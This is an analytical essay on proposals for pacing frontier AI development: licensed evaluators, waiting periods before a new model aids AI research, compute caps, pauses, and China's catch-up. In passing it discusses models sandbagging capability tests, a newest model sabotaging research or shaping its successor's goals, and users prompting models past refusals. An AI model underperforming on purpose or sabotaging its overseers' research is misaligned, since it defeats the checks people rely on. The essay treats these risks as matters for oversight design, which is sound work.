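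### Who picks and pays the evaluator

Under the July bill, a company chooses which licensed IVO to hire. An IVO that wants to keep a rich client has a reason to be lenient, and a company can look for one that will be. Financial auditors, who are also paid by the companies they audit, have the same problem. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years before Enron collapsed in 2001.

The bill has some protections against this. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its sources of funding. For the yearly compliance audit, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The bill also gives evaluators a good reason to document the problems they find. An IVO would lose its license if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the failing and recommended an adequate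 fix that the company ignored.

But the bill would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. A victim could win only by proving willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This might persuade more organizations to assess models, since one lawsuit could bankrupt a small nonprofit, but it would remove one of the usual penalties for doing it badly.

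If the government assigned evaluators, as in Trahan's November version, companies could no longer shop around for them. Evaluators would still have a financial conflict of interest if companies paid them, but they would have much less reason to be lenient because they couldn't lose a client by being strict. Officials could then use their choice of evaluator to favor one company or punish another. Choosing at random among qualified evaluators would be one way to limit this risk.

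### Are there enough evaluators?

There are probably not enough outside assessors yet. METR is working inside Anthropic and is also one of OpenAI's four assessors, which suggests that the pool is small. The sponsors of the July bill seem to have expected a shortage of independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report each year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand. The duty to hire an IVO would begin one year after the Commerce Department licensed the first one able to take on a client.

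This makes the timetable slow. If the July bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by late December. Even if the department licensed an IVO the day it issued the rules, the largest developers could wait until late December 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the middle of 2029. In September 2026, Amodei was worried about what AI agents might do within 6 to 12 months. Voluntary arrangements would have to cover the period before that first report, or Congress would have to let existing evaluators start under temporary licenses.

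Even with enough people, methods would still be a problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a different proposal, OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, and found that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods "that do not yet exist". The same objection applies to the FRONTIER Act. Before licensing an IVO, the Under Secretary would have to find that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses are acceptably safe. Nobody can honestly make that finding today. Officials would have to either license no one or read the standard loosely, and they would probably read it loosely, since the law would do nothing without licensed evaluators.

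### When the evaluator and the company disagree

Under the July bill, the company has 14 days after the IVO delivers its report to describe what it will do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send the government its response, including the IVO's opinion.

The bill requires little after that. The Under Secretary can order a further assessment to check whether the company has made the changes. The penalties in this part of the bill apply to a company that refuses access, skips a required report or misrepresents the facts, but not to one that openly rejects the IVO's advice. The IVO must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce for a possible emergency order only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, and it has 72 hours to do so.

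A serious problem that isn't imminent could therefore go unfixed. Suppose an IVO finds that a company's protection of its model weights is too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service. The law would allow the company to reply that its security is fine, the IVO to disagree in writing, and the government to file both letters, without anyone making the weights safer.

Corrective orders are meant for this kind of case. An official could order the company to fix its security by a certain date while it kept running and selling the model. Officials are more likely to do this than to halt a model worth billions of dollars, because it is a much easier decision. They would still have to decide who is right, and often rule against a company that knows its own systems far better than they do. Lifland, who supports all three principles, thinks contested judgment calls about blocking models are unavoidable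 given the current state of risk assessment. The same is probably true of corrective orders. The Office of AI Security would need its own experts, or it would defer to whichever side sounded more confident.

A company in a close race might decide to pay a fine rather than obey a corrective order. The July bill's maximum penalty for breaking its evaluation rules is $1 million per violation per day. If corrective orders carried the same penalty, a company that ignored one for a year would owe up to $365 million, or about 0.4% of what Anthropic raised when it went public. The July bill would also let the Attorney General ask a court to order compliance, and a similar power to enforce corrective orders would be harder for a company to treat as a business expense.

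## A waiting period before a new model may help build the next

Amodei's fourth principle would require a waiting period even for a model that had passed every test, whereas an evaluator's report that a model is dangerous doesn't slow anyone down by itself. After a company trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" (wording that Lifland quotes), nobody could use that model to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models until the period ended. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a "qualified agency" could lengthen it substantially.

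In the meantime, the company could test the model, sell it, or let its accountants use it. Its researchers could also keep using older models to build the next one.

Amodei chose this rule because he sees RSI as a spectrum, from writing code that filters data to full RSI, and wants the law to draw a line somewhere in between. The obvious lines are hard to define. A law could ban certain tasks, but writing a training script is mundane when it saves an engineer an hour and alarming when an AI has also designed the whole training run. A law could instead require human involvement, but an engineer who approves everything without reading it might count. The waiting period is based on the model's age. An inspector would need to know when training ended and what people used the model for afterwards, which is easier to establish than whether anyone still understands the research.

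Amodei compared the wait to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running away (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). In AI, the chain reaction is each better model speeding up the research that produces the next. Under a 75-day wait, a model would have to be 75 days old before it could help build a successor, so at most four complete waits would fit into a year, however fast the research became.

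### How much time a wait would buy

The delay to AI progress would be shorter than the wait, because research continues with the old model. As an illustration, suppose a new model makes research s times as fast as the old one, and the company has to wait W days before using it. In those W days, researchers with the old model get through work that would have taken W/s days with the new one. They lose the difference:

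delay per generation = W − W/s = W(1 − 1/s)

If s is 1.5, a 75-day wait (the middle of Amodei's range) costs 25 days, and a 14-day wait costs about 5.

| Speed-up from the new model (s) | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 days | 7 days |
| 1.2 | 2.3 days | 12.5 days |
| 1.5 | 4.7 days | 25 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 37.5 days |
| 5 | 11 days | 60 days |

The rule slows AI development only a little when each model is slightly better than the last, and much more when each is much better. Lifland and colleagues, who proposed a nine-month version in August, consider this an advantage. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid have less reason to object, because if they are right, the rule won't slow development much.

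An s of 1.5 is roughly the effect of doubling a company's research staff without adding chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to (research labor)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. In that model, if a new AI doubled the effective amount of research labor and computing power stayed the same, research would go 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast.

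That is probably too high for a single generation today. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a speed-up due to AI of about 1.7. But that figure compares today's AI with no AI, whereas s compares a new model with its predecessor. If the next model raised the total speed-up from 1.7 to 2, s would be only about 1.2, and a 75-day wait would delay progress by 11 days. Tadepalli thinks AI's share of the acceleration is under 50%, because Anthropic would have had good reason to give its researchers more computing power as AI made them more productive. If so, s is probably lower still.

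The formula leaves out several things that matter:

- It assumes that the remaining work on the next model would outlast the wait. Suppose that work would take 60 days with the old model and 40 with the new one. Under a 75-day wait, the company finishes in 60 days and loses 20, not 25. But it then starts on the following generation with a model two steps behind its best, so the losses grow later on.
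- It treats research as if all of it sped up equally. A large training run takes weeks whichever model wrote the code, and new chips keep arriving during the wait.
- It ignores how companies would adapt. Researchers could save the problems that most need the new model until the wait ended, and do other work first. That would make the delay shorter.

Amodei's rule also doesn't address what people could learn during the wait. It is meant to limit the speed of development, but the time could also be used for testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a more detailed proposal by annawang (2026), points out that some problems take a long time to surface, including those involving swarms of agents, long tasks and memory. Two weeks of testing would be unlikely to catch something like the message board that OpenAI's agents shared, and even 60 days might not be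 enough.

Keeping the newest models out of AI research has another benefit that a count of days doesn't capture. Lifland and colleagues note that it delays the point at which a model can sabotage that research or shape its successor to share its own goals. If the newest model turns out to be badly misaligned, it would be much better to find out before it has worked on the next one.

### The AI Futures Project's estimates

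Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has simulated the waiting period with a more elaborate model of AI progress. In the simulation, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, if companies kept to it throughout, would delay them by a median of about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively.

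The second milestone is delayed more because more generations, each losing some time, come before it. For comparison, five generations at s = 1.5 would lose 125 days to a 75-day wait, or a little over four months. The agreement is partly luck, since nobody knows how many generations remain or how large each jump will be.

Gould and Bostock ran the group's latest model for a third milestone, superintelligence, and found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Since they used the same model, their results aren't independent support for Lifland's. They do show how far the proposal falls short of Amodei's September goal of gaining an extra year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months. The real figure is probably higher, because the 60-day wait adds less delay per day of waiting than the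 14-day wait. So the agency's power to lengthen the wait may matter more than the initial wait Congress sets.

All of these figures are uncertain, and Lifland's are medians of wide distributions. He describes two of his assumptions as generous. One is that the wait begins in January 2027, though the new Congress could hardly put a law into force in its first month. The other is that the wait covers every incremental improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's version covers only significant improvements.

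This is a serious problem if the group's forecasts are right. All of its forecasters now think AI will probably be able to fully automate AI research sometime in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A waiting period that took effect in January 2028 would then be too late to delay that milestone, though it could still slow later progress.

But the forecasts depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check yet. *AI Takeoff* (2026), by ronbodkin, adapts the group's model to assume that AI improves more slowly at one part of research, judging whether a good test result will translate into something useful in the real world. Cutting that skill's rate of improvement to one sixth of the original moved the white-collar milestone from June 2027 to February 2029. On that timeline, Congress would have time to pass a law before it was needed, but each new model would probably also speed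 up research less, so a wait of the same length would gain less time per generation.

### Anthropic's two voluntary steps

Anthropic has adopted a waiting period "as an experiment". For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Amodei argues that even a wait this short at least stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, but a two-day wait would do that too. Lifland is more positive, calling the effect "non-negligible" and saying that the company will get useful practice.

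The other step is to delay Anthropic's next training run from November to January. The delay applies to pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and lasts at least six weeks. Amodei says he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by then. He says no incident prompted the delay.

The six-week training pause is longer than the 14-day waiting period, but Lifland's group estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is short because research continued during the pause. Anthropic's staff could spend November and December finding better training methods, then use them all in the run that starts in January. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls this buildup of unused progress a "software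 overhang". It can lead to a sudden jump when training resumes, and thieves can steal the unused methods in the meantime.

Still, the number of days doesn't fully measure what the delay achieved. Amodei says the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He doesn't break them down by severity, and 18,000 trivial flaws might matter less than one serious one.

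The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the steps are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days before what he expects to be a catastrophe. After the September essay, he compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50. He now thinks slowing to 85 km/h would have been a more accurate comparison.

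He intentionally overestimates the benefit at 84 days by assuming no progress during each wait. If research continued with the old model and s = 1.5, six generations would lose only 28 days.

Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, unconditionally. Amodei's general argument about defection applies here too. But if a wait gives the world little extra time, it also sets the company back little in the race. At s = 1.5, a 60-day wait would set Anthropic back 20 days per generation. The company has already accepted a six-week delay to a training run, and could probably accept the longer wait for a generation or two. It couldn't keep this up indefinitely, because the losses would add up and get larger as the models improved.

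Häggström's conclusion depends on his view that Anthropic's current path probably ends in disaster. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower could reasonably see the 14-day wait as an easy way to test a rule that might later bind everyone.

### Hard cases

The principle is one sentence long, and a bill would have to settle many questions that it leaves open.

A company could avoid the waiting period by making many small upgrades. If it updates its model every two weeks, and each version makes research 3% faster than the one before, research is 34% faster after ten updates, but no single update is large enough to require a wait. Annawang proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait. With a threshold of 10%, the fourth version would then have to wait.

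A company could also start the waiting period early by declaring a half-trained model finished, improving it for 75 days, and then putting the much better version to work. To prevent this, annawang would have the company file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. The waiting period would start on filing and apply only to those weights. The company could keep training the model, but each later version would need its own filing and wait. Researchers would then always work with a version at least 75 days old, which is close to what Lifland's group simulated.

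**Routine code and data filters.** A data filter that a new model wrote during the wait would improve a future model's training data and therefore its capabilities, even though Amodei calls this kind of work mundane. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) count data filtering and anything else that improves capabilities as capabilities work, though they admit that many edge cases exist.

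A strict reading seems better here because the company would lose little. The previous model can do a truly routine task nearly as well as the newest one, so if the company insists on the newest, the task probably isn't routine.

**Safety research.** Anthropic's own wait doesn't apply to safety and security work, according to Parekh. There is a good case for this exemption, because Anthropic's models did much of the work of finding those 18,000 security issues, and a company should be able to defend itself with the best tools it has.

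A lot of research improves both safety and capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also more useful. Anthropic's commitment covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities. Under that wording, a company could call a project safety research and keep any capability gains it produced. The principle that Amodei proposes for the law covers any use that enhances capabilities, whatever its purpose, so a company might have to stop valuable safety work because it also improved capabilities.

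Lifland and colleagues suggest getting around this for safety research in general by making companies publish it. A company that used its safety allowance to improve capabilities would then be using up its own allowance on results its competitors could also use. Publication wouldn't suit all safety work, since nobody should publish a list of unfixed security flaws, and researchers may avoid using their best internal methods if they have to reveal them. Lifland and colleagues would let auditors approve some redactions. They would drop the exemption for safety work if it proved too complicated or too easy to abuse.

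Emergencies need a separate exemption. If a harmful model were already causing damage and the company had just trained one that could stop it, waiting 75 days would make no sense. Annawang would let the auditor release one named version early for that incident only, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

If OpenAI released a new model while Anthropic's was still in its waiting period, Anthropic's voluntary commitment would not stop it from using OpenAI's model for research, because the commitment covers only models that Anthropic trains. Amodei's wording for the law is broader, since it refers to "a frontier AI model" without saying whose. On that reading, Anthropic's researchers, like OpenAI's own, could not use OpenAI's model until OpenAI's wait was over. Each company would need to know when the others' waits ended, so the agency would probably have to publish the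 dates.

Without a rule like this, two companies could get around the law by selling each other access to their newest models. A company could also hire an outside firm to do research with its new model and buy the results. For a different pacing rule, Lifland and colleagues address a similar problem by having companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside.

If the waiting period applied only to models that beat every other company's, the leader would have to wait while its followers didn't, and its advantage would shrink with each generation. Comparing each new model with the same company's last one would treat companies more equally, but it would also slow down a company that was just catching up with others.

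### Should the public have the model during the wait?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the waiting period and, in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), proposes adding the condition that no model may help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Six days before Amodei's essay, Brinton had suggested a simpler rule in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, that companies may use only publicly released models for their own research.

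Both worry that the leading companies will stop releasing their best models. Patel argues that as RSI speeds up, releasing models will bring more trouble and less benefit to a company that cares mainly about reaching superintelligence first. His rule would let a company use a model for research only after releasing it, so outsiders would see the model and could find its faults.

Patel answers the objection that some models are too dangerous to release by arguing that such a model is even more dangerous inside a data center, building its successor. He claims that the problems a company has to solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it has to solve before trusting the model with RSI.

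This argument is persuasive for loss of control but not for misuse. A model might be honest with its developers and still be too easy for a terrorist to trick into helping with a biological weapon. The company's engineers aren't trying to build one, so that weakness matters much less inside the company. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that catch misuse, and under Patel's rule it couldn't use those models for AI research either. Patel might welcome that, but the rule would also put pressure on a company to release a model before its safeguards were ready, because the 90-day wait wouldn't start until the release.

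Public release would also let foreign competitors use the model for their own AI research while American companies waited. Patel suggests that released models could refuse to do frontier machine learning research. That would help only as long as users couldn't prompt the models into complying.

### How anyone would check

Catching a violation is harder than it may appear, because the forbidden thing is a particular use of a model that the company is free to use in other ways. Lifland lists what an auditor would have to verify:

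- None of the company's internal work on AI research is running on a restricted model.
- Work that looks like service to outside customers really is, and nobody is bringing research done by a publicly available model back into the company.
- The company isn't using a competitor's restricted model.
- The auditor knows about all of the company's computing power, since a hidden cluster would make every other check worthless.

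Dean and Larsen describe the records that would make this possible. The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, when, and on what data. When employees used a model internally, the log would also show which model they used and which research jobs it launched. An auditor could then search for any research job that traces back to a model still in its waiting period. Embedded evaluators, who would already have access, could run this search, and whistleblowers might report anything missing from the logs.

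Dean and Larsen estimate that strong auditing could keep the error in a company's reported use of computing power to about 6%, even if the company was trying to cheat. They designed the system mainly to support limits on how much computing power goes to AI research. An error of 6% is tolerable for that, but more worrying for a waiting period, because a new model might need very little computing power to suggest the one idea that fixes a failing training run. An engineer could ask it for help with a permitted task, notice a clever method in the answer, and use the method in research the next day without that use appearing in any log.

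Annawang's version is easier to enforce because it bans all internal use of the new model except safety testing, so the auditor wouldn't have to judge whether a piece of code counts as AI research. But employees outside the testing team couldn't use the model during the wait. Amodei's narrower rule would restrict companies less, though auditors would have to separate AI research from other uses. Lifland and colleagues think that this "seems doable with some iteration", which may be right for agents running large experiments but is probably too hopeful for casual advice.

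### Banning RSI instead

Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement (RSI) to stop AI systems from advancing autonomously beyond human control. The effect of such a ban would depend almost entirely on which kind of RSI it covers.

If the ban covered RSI to any degree, companies could no longer use AI in AI research. Lifland and colleagues mention this as the extreme version of their own proposal. If AI currently makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, a year's worth of progress would take about 20 months without it. That is a much larger slowdown than a 75-day wait would cause now, and the gap would widen as models improved. But the ban would also apply to routine data filters and chip code. It would need a rule for ordinary software with AI built in, such as search engines and code editors, and an exemption if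 Congress wanted safety researchers to keep using AI.

Hickenlooper's concern with autonomy suggests that he means closer to full RSI. Banning that would change nothing today, since by Amodei's account no AI can do it yet. Once one could, the company that built it would have an incentive to keep a few people nominally in charge, and regulators would again be arguing about how much human involvement is enough.

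The waiting period avoids that argument and would slow companies' progress toward full RSI, but by itself it doesn't prohibit full RSI. Once a 90-day wait was over, a model could legally design and train its successor without any human understanding the result. Amodei has warned about full RSI himself, so he has good reason to support a ban on it as well.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes an option between the two, called a freeze. The law would set a level of capability, and no model above it could do AI research, however old it was. Elifland and romeo slightly prefer caps on computing power for AI research, but would ideally combine caps with a wait or a freeze. They think a permanent freeze in one country would be feasible only if the level were fairly high. A freeze would also depend on accurate tests, and a company could train its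 model to do badly on them. They expect auditors to be able to detect this, partly by giving the model extra training on AI research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

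## Slowing the whole industry, and how that differs from a pause

A waiting period limits which models can help with AI research, but not how fast a company can move with the models it may still use. Amodei's fifth principle would limit that speed, because it covers the pace of the whole industry.

Several other proposals sound similar. Suppose a company has just trained a model much better at hacking than any before it, and is planning the next one.

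- Under a **waiting period**, the company could sell the model at once but couldn't use it for AI research for 60 to 90 days. It could start training the next model whenever it liked.
- Under the **fifth principle**, the company might have to hold the model back until its safeguards improved, or make do with less computing power for research. Development would continue, but more slowly.
- Under a **pause**, the company couldn't develop a more capable model at all until a certain date or until certain conditions held. It could go on selling the models it had.
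- Under a **permanent ban on superintelligence**, the company could carry on as before until its models came close to the banned level, and would then have to stop for good.

In September, Amodei described pacing as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, and having outside evaluators confirm it. Leicht compares pacing to "flattening the curve", with development speeding up when security is good and slowing down when institutions can't cope.

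But strict pacing can turn into a pause. If the law blocks unsafe models and no company can show that its next model is safe, everyone has to stop.

### Blocking models at capability thresholds

Amodei prefers to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as Lifland quotes him. For example, the law might set a threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended company network unaided. A company could train and use a model above that threshold only if its monitoring, safeguards and protection of the model's weights met a higher standard.

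AI companies already have internal rules of this kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found thresholds in every company policy it studied in 2024. The thresholds covered abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research. When a model approaches a threshold, the policies call for better security and more safeguards on deployment. Under Amodei's principle, the company would no longer make the final decision on whether it had done enough.

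Someone would have to measure capability, and the companies disagree about how much to rely on a single number. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but thinks a limit based on loss has drawbacks that a complete system would need to offset.

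A limit on loss wouldn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stop just short of the limit, spend a year on reinforcement learning, and end up with a far more dangerous model whose official loss was the same.

Testing the finished model avoids this problem. Lifland and colleagues suggest using a score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests on one scale, and keeping some of the tests private so that companies can't train for them. A company might still train its model to underperform, though it might not need to if it could persuade the assessors that its safeguards were good enough for a very capable model.

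### Capping the computing power spent on AI research

The AI Futures Project would limit the resources that go into AI research, which are easier to measure than danger. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, the same audited logs that could be used to enforce a waiting period would record how much of a company's computing power goes into improving capabilities. The company would publish the totals, and the law could cap that share.

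| Use of computing power in Dean and Larsen's example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that catch misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They estimate that a somewhat stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves extremely fast because AI is doing the research. That delay is at least twice as long as the one the Project expects from a 60-to-90-day waiting period, though Congress couldn't pass either measure by January.

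A rough calculation with Tadepalli's model of research speed shows why the effect is so large. If research labor stayed the same, cutting the share of computing power from 64% to 15% would multiply the speed of research by (15/64)^0.45, or about 0.52. Progress would be slower still because labor would also fall, since the AI agents that do some of the research need computing power.

A cap set as a percentage gets weaker as total computing power grows. If a company doubled its total every year, 15% of it would exceed 64% of today's total after a little over two years. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggests a fixed cap on research instead, set at 10% of what companies spend on computing at the end of 2026, or even at zero.

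Companies could try to get around a cap in several ways:

- **Using customers as a cover.** An outside firm could pay to generate training data with the company's model and then sell the data back. The records would show ordinary service to a customer. Besides the ban on buying AI-generated data, Lifland and colleagues would stop companies from training on customers' data.
- **Stockpiling.** A company could generate a lot of training data before the cap took effect and use it afterwards.
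- **Relabeling.** A company could describe capabilities work as safety work, as it could under a waiting period that exempts safety research.
- **Hiding chips.** A hidden cluster would defeat a cap as easily as a waiting period, so Lifland wants auditors to have a verified account of a company's computing power whichever method Congress picks.

A cap also doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. If a company caught its model trying to sabotage research, the cap wouldn't require the company to do anything. And as Lifland and colleagues concede, a constant cap adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Extra time is more valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models can do more of the safety research.

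The effect of a slowdown depends partly on how companies use the computing power they free up. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among capabilities, safety and customers. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers that chance to 51%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers it by at most one more percentage point.

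Gan's regulator limits how long it may delay any capability, which rules out a long slowdown from the start, so the result is weaker evidence against caps than it seems. It is more useful as a warning about the reallocation in Dean and Larsen's example, where most of the freed computing power goes to customers. If Gan is right about the value of early safety research, more of that computing power should go to such research.

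### Why the AI Futures Project prefers a cap for now

In August, the Project described something close to Amodei's approach as its ideal. Outside assessors would estimate the risk each company was running, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Lifland and colleagues know that a 1% monthly risk is enormous by the standards of other industries. With three companies at the limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months. They chose the number because they doubted the United States could do much better alone without falling behind China.

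The disagreement with Amodei is mostly about what regulators can do today. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve. Companies would probably continue to do dangerous things, but "with a stamp of approval".

This is the best argument for starting with a cap. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem, because it relies on officials to certify evaluation methods that don't yet exist. An auditor who counts chip-hours can be wrong or corrupt too, but another auditor can check the count. A cap is also harder to use against a company that officials dislike, because every company would face the same percentage.

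Westover also compares threshold rules to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should slow down earlier, in case the brakes are worse than expected. For an AI company, the equivalent of bad brakes would be a training run that produces a much more capable model than anyone predicted.

Westover also criticizes rules that only block dangerous deployments, because thieves could steal a company's algorithms and build the dangerous model themselves. This objection applies less well to Amodei's version, which would also block training and require security to improve along with capabilities. Still, a thief could take useful methods long before any model reached a threshold.

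Threshold rules might also make dangerous behavior harder to see. If a bad test result can stop a product, companies have a reason to avoid difficult tests. Mandatory testing would help, but only for the tests regulators thought to require.

Congress could use both methods. It could begin with a cap, which needs less judgment, and relax it for companies that met demanding safety standards once assessors could apply those standards reliably. A cap would also work well alongside a waiting period or freeze. As elifland and romeo see it, the cap slows companies immediately and the other rules do more in the long run.

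### Amodei's case against a pause

In the November essay, Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a pause:

1. Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.
2. AI has great benefits.
3. It is possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop.

Competition from authoritarian states is a strong objection to a long pause by the United States alone. It doesn't apply to a pause that China also observes, and Amodei has said that he could accept a global pause if it were verifiable and included China. His opposition therefore depends largely on whether anyone could negotiate and verify such an agreement.

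That objection also isn't decisive against a short or conditional pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a plan in which one leading company stops capabilities research and moves the staff to alignment and products. If the others don't follow, it starts training again, having lost only some of its lead. Irving admits that companies would find it hard to promise this, because they would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals were following.

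Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to get an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing. Leicht is more worried about the restart, and thinks halting and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder.

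A pause would delay AI's benefits, and Amodei feels that loss personally. He wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, even a one-year pause would result in many deaths.

A pause on new models would leave the current ones in use, though, so medical researchers could keep working with them. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, also thinks a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it. KatjaGrace compares people who don't want to stop to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. The analogy counters the fear of a permanent stop, but it doesn't account for the people who would die during a temporary one. Whether their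 deaths outweigh the reduction in risk depends on how large that reduction is.

**Safe development.** The third premise can be true and still give little support to Amodei's conclusion, because building AI safely may be possible in twenty years but not in two. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful engineering will be enough.

Amodei makes two claims about how much pacing could achieve. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk, and in November that the right choices could make the risks "very small". The first is easier to defend. In an illustrative example from Lifland and colleagues, good regulation in the United States alone cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%, which is a great reduction but leaves a risk that is not very small.

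Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. The American lead over China is much too short for such a slowdown, so he concludes that the United States probably needs an international agreement. Amodei's plan might be enough if a year or two of work on current models would solve most of the alignment problem, but no domestic law can provide enough time if that work takes ten years.

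### Sanders and Slotkin

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has called for a pause that would apply now and a ban on superintelligence that would limit what companies could build after the pause ended. To enforce the ban, regulators would need to tell when a model was getting close to superintelligence. Amodei's thresholds have the same measurement problem.

A pause bill would also have to state when the pause ends. If the pause ended on a fixed date, a software overhang could build up during it, as with Anthropic's training delay. If it ended when AI was safe enough, somebody would have to judge that, and Westover's objection to safety judgments would apply here too. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed a joint committee of Congress, which could work on such questions but wouldn't by itself slow any company down.

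### Would China catch up?

Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at about 4 to 8 months. They estimate that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if the United States halted completely, because many of China's gains come from American algorithms and from distillation.

Taken literally, these figures imply that China by itself would make 4 to 8 months' worth of American progress in a year, or between a third and two thirds of American speed. If the United States slowed to half speed and China could no longer copy it, China would need four years to close an 8-month gap, even at the faster pace. In those four years the United States would make two years' worth of progress, a delay of two years.

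That calculation is optimistic, because China will go on copying to some extent and its own models may soon speed up its research. The group expects domestic pacing to gain "at most a year or so". Still, the calculation shows why copying matters so much to any plan for pacing.

In a passage that Stanton quotes, Amodei says that democracies can "get the best of both worlds" by regulating at home while export controls and better security hold China back. The three China bills that he supports, which Mowshowitz lists, deal mainly with hardware as introduced:

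- The MATCH Act would press allied countries to match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China.
- The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales.
- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to verify the location of advanced chips, which would make smuggling easier to detect.

None of the three was law on 30 November, when Amodei was still asking for them. Unless Congress passes them, alone or in the annual defense bill, before the new Congress starts on 3 January, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

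Even if all three pass, they will work slowly. Chips already in China will keep running, and a company there can train on an American model's answers without importing anything. This practice, called distillation, is hard to stop while American companies sell access to their models, because a Chinese developer can pose as an ordinary customer. In its June framework, Anthropic proposed giving developers channels to report distillation attacks to a government agency. That might help companies spot an attacker who has already been reported, but it wouldn't stop new ones.

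**Model security** probably matters most. If China stole the weights of the best American model, the United States would lose its lead immediately, however many chips it had kept from China. American companies aren't ready for such an attack. Westover cites an October report that researchers from a cybersecurity start-up had breached Anthropic, and a foreign intelligence service would have far more resources.

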